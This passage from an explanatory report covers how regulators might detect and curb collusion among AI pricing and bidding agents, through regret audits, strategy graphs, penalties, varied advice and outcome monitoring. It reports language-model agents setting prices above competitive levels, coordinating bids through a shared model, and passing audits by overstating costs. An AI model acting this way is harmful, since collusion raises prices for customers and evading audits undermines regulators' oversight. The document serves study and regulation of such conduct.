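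The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The original model averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning when it reasoned before answering. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the agents also had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

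### Auditing each seller separately

Separate checks can constrain a whole group if they measure the right thing. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a statistical test that a regulator can apply to each seller's own records. The test uses calibrated regret, a stricter version of the regret in the model by Collina and colleagues.

For each price that a seller used, the auditor looks at all the rounds in which the seller charged it and asks whether a different price would have earned more in those rounds, taking the rivals' prices as given. Let σ be a rule that replaces every price p with another price σ(p), and let uₜ be the seller's profit in round t as a function of its own price. Then

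calibrated regret = max_σ (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

A seller passes the test if this figure is close to zero. Hotels that all charge more on busy nights can pass, because the test compares alternatives separately for each price a hotel chose.

Ordinary regret is too lenient a test because it compares what a seller earned only with what the best single price would have earned. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, one seller always charges 0.66, well above its competitive price of about 0.55. The other seller can recognize customers who will not pay much, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn it more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it charges 0.66, so it fails the stricter test.

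If every seller passes the audit, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game, in which no seller gains by departing from their price. This rules out prices that hold only because of the threat of retaliation. For example, a coordinated offer of 90 pays for a sawmill in the long run, once the other mills have reacted, but it fails the audit because it was not the best offer given what the other mills offered that week.

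Costs are the main weakness. The regulator may not know a seller's costs, so Hartline and colleagues let the seller pass if its prices would be sensible for any cost within a plausible range. Take the two hotels from the earlier example, which have no costs and sell 12 − 2a + b rooms each, where a is a hotel's own price and b its rival's. If each room did cost c, the competitive price would be

p = 4 + 2c / 3.

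Two colluding hotels with no costs could charge the monopoly price of 6 and still pass if the regulator thought that a room might cost 3 to provide. If the regulator could rule out costs above 1.5, the highest price that both could charge and still pass would be 5.

The test also requires an estimate of what other prices would have earned, so sellers have to try them occasionally. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) supports this kind of regulation and gives a formula for how much data is enough. The number of rounds required quadruples if the regulator tolerates half as much regret, or if the seller is half as likely to try each price. A seller who changes prices once a month might never produce enough data.

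*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) revises the audit so that algorithms no longer have to try every price. The revised audit uses the highest regret consistent with the records, so sellers with too little data fail. But sellers can still pass by pretending to have higher costs.

Hartline and colleagues designed the audit for algorithms that set prices themselves. With an algorithm that only recommends prices, the regulator would have to choose whether to test the recommendations or the prices that managers charged. If managers often override the recommendations, one set of prices could pass the audit and the other fail.

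### Coordination that no single record shows

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some profitable coordination leaves no trace in any one agent's record. Suppose two bidders in an auction each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the seller receives the higher bid. On average, the seller receives 2/3 if the bids are independent, but only 1/2 if the two bidders always bid the same random amount. Each bidder's own bids look the same in both cases, so no amount of data on one bidder can reveal the difference.

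Xu and colleagues argue that audits based on regret would also miss coordinated bidding. Ordinary bids vary in ways an auditor can't explain, and this variation already looks like regret. A threshold lenient enough for ordinary bidders would also let coordinated bidders pass. Xu and colleagues support this argument with simulations but have not proved it in general.

Agents built on the same model can become linked in this way without exchanging messages. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. After they accounted for everything an auditor could observe, the bids of two agents based on the same model had a correlation of 0.053, while those of agents based on different models had almost none. The same-model correlation is weak. If the unexplained parts of two bids followed a normal distribution, it would reduce what the seller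 gains from their variation by less than 3 percent.

Comparing bidders with each other reveals such links in simulations, but they are harder to detect in real markets. In 24 days of data from auctions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, ordinary bidders behaved so similarly that a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. In their data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators, and grouping the identities by operator more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration.

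The same count would be useful for human oversight, although nobody in these studies tried it. Ten managers who follow one adviser and rarely change its defaults may be making far fewer than ten independent decisions.

Another approach is to examine the algorithms together. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) assumes that an auditor can query each firm's algorithm for the price it would set in every situation. The auditor then maps which combination of prices each combination leads to.

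In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, two sellers choosing among six prices can produce 36 combinations. If both use the experiment's algorithm, a shared price of 4 repeats, a shared price of 1 leads to 4, and the other 34 combinations lead to a shared price of 1. Every route from an undercut back to the high price therefore passes through this punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that one measure of this pattern, how often a single combination lies on the routes between others, was strongly correlated with how collusive self-learning algorithms were.

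The method requires algorithms that do not change during the audit, and it describes an advisory market only while people accept the recommendations. A manager who overrides a price moves the market to a point on the map that the algorithms did not choose.

### Changing incentives and varying the advice

An authority can also change the agents' incentives so that coordination is no longer profitable. In Garra's experiment, a penalty lowered language models' prices more than a warning did. The chance of detection rose with the average price in the market, and each seller's penalty also depended on its own past overcharging. When the models were given the wording that had produced high prices, the penalties took less than 5 percent of their profits.

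The warning had a less consistent effect. With the wording that encouraged low prices, the average price was slightly higher with the warning (1.45) than without it (1.40), though both were below the competitive price and the difference may be due to chance. The penalty also has a practical drawback, because the regulator has to know the competitive price. Garra could calculate it from the formula for demand, but a real regulator would have to estimate it. Too high an estimate would leave some collusion unpunished, and too low an estimate would penalize sellers for competing.

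Varied advice can also weaken coordination, but only some kinds of variety seem to do so. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, two patient language models set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. This excess fell to 2 percent when a self-learning algorithm with a fixed strategy replaced one of the models, and to 8 percent when that algorithm kept learning. Pairing a large language model with a smaller one left the excess at 21 percent, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A rule that only required competitors to use different models could therefore achieve little.

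In the congestion game, trips were shorter when agents received different information. With 20 agents, trips took 71 minutes when all of them saw only the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the tip and the warning. When five received the tip and the warning and the rest saw travel times, trips took 65 minutes. The five tended to avoid the road that would otherwise have been too crowded.

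Varied advice is a disadvantage where people need to coordinate. Two drivers at a crossing are safer if they follow the same traffic light than if each has a different adviser. An authority would have to show that the shared advice does more harm than good before requiring varied advice.

### Measuring what happens to everyone

The most direct way to oversee a group is to measure joint outcomes, including those of people who have no agent. In the sawmill example, that means tracking what landowners receive. In the congestion game, it means reporting travel times separately for people and agents, as Ezaki and colleagues recommend. Such monitoring can detect harm from retaliation, a shared model or a common mistake, however often people approved their agents' actions.

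Monitoring prices is less useful for finding the cause of a change. Log prices might fall because the agents coordinated or because fewer people were building houses. To tell which, a monitor needs a comparison, such as similar regions where the mills use different advisers or none. Petrol stations and apartments provide such comparisons because they have many local markets. There may be no comparison available when all the agents operate in one worldwide market.

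The monitor also needs data from every competitor, and pooled confidential data was central to the case against RealPage. A software vendor that monitored its own customers for coordination would hold information that could help it coordinate them. A public authority that sold no recommendations would be safer, provided it did not publish competitors' current prices in enough detail for their agents to use.
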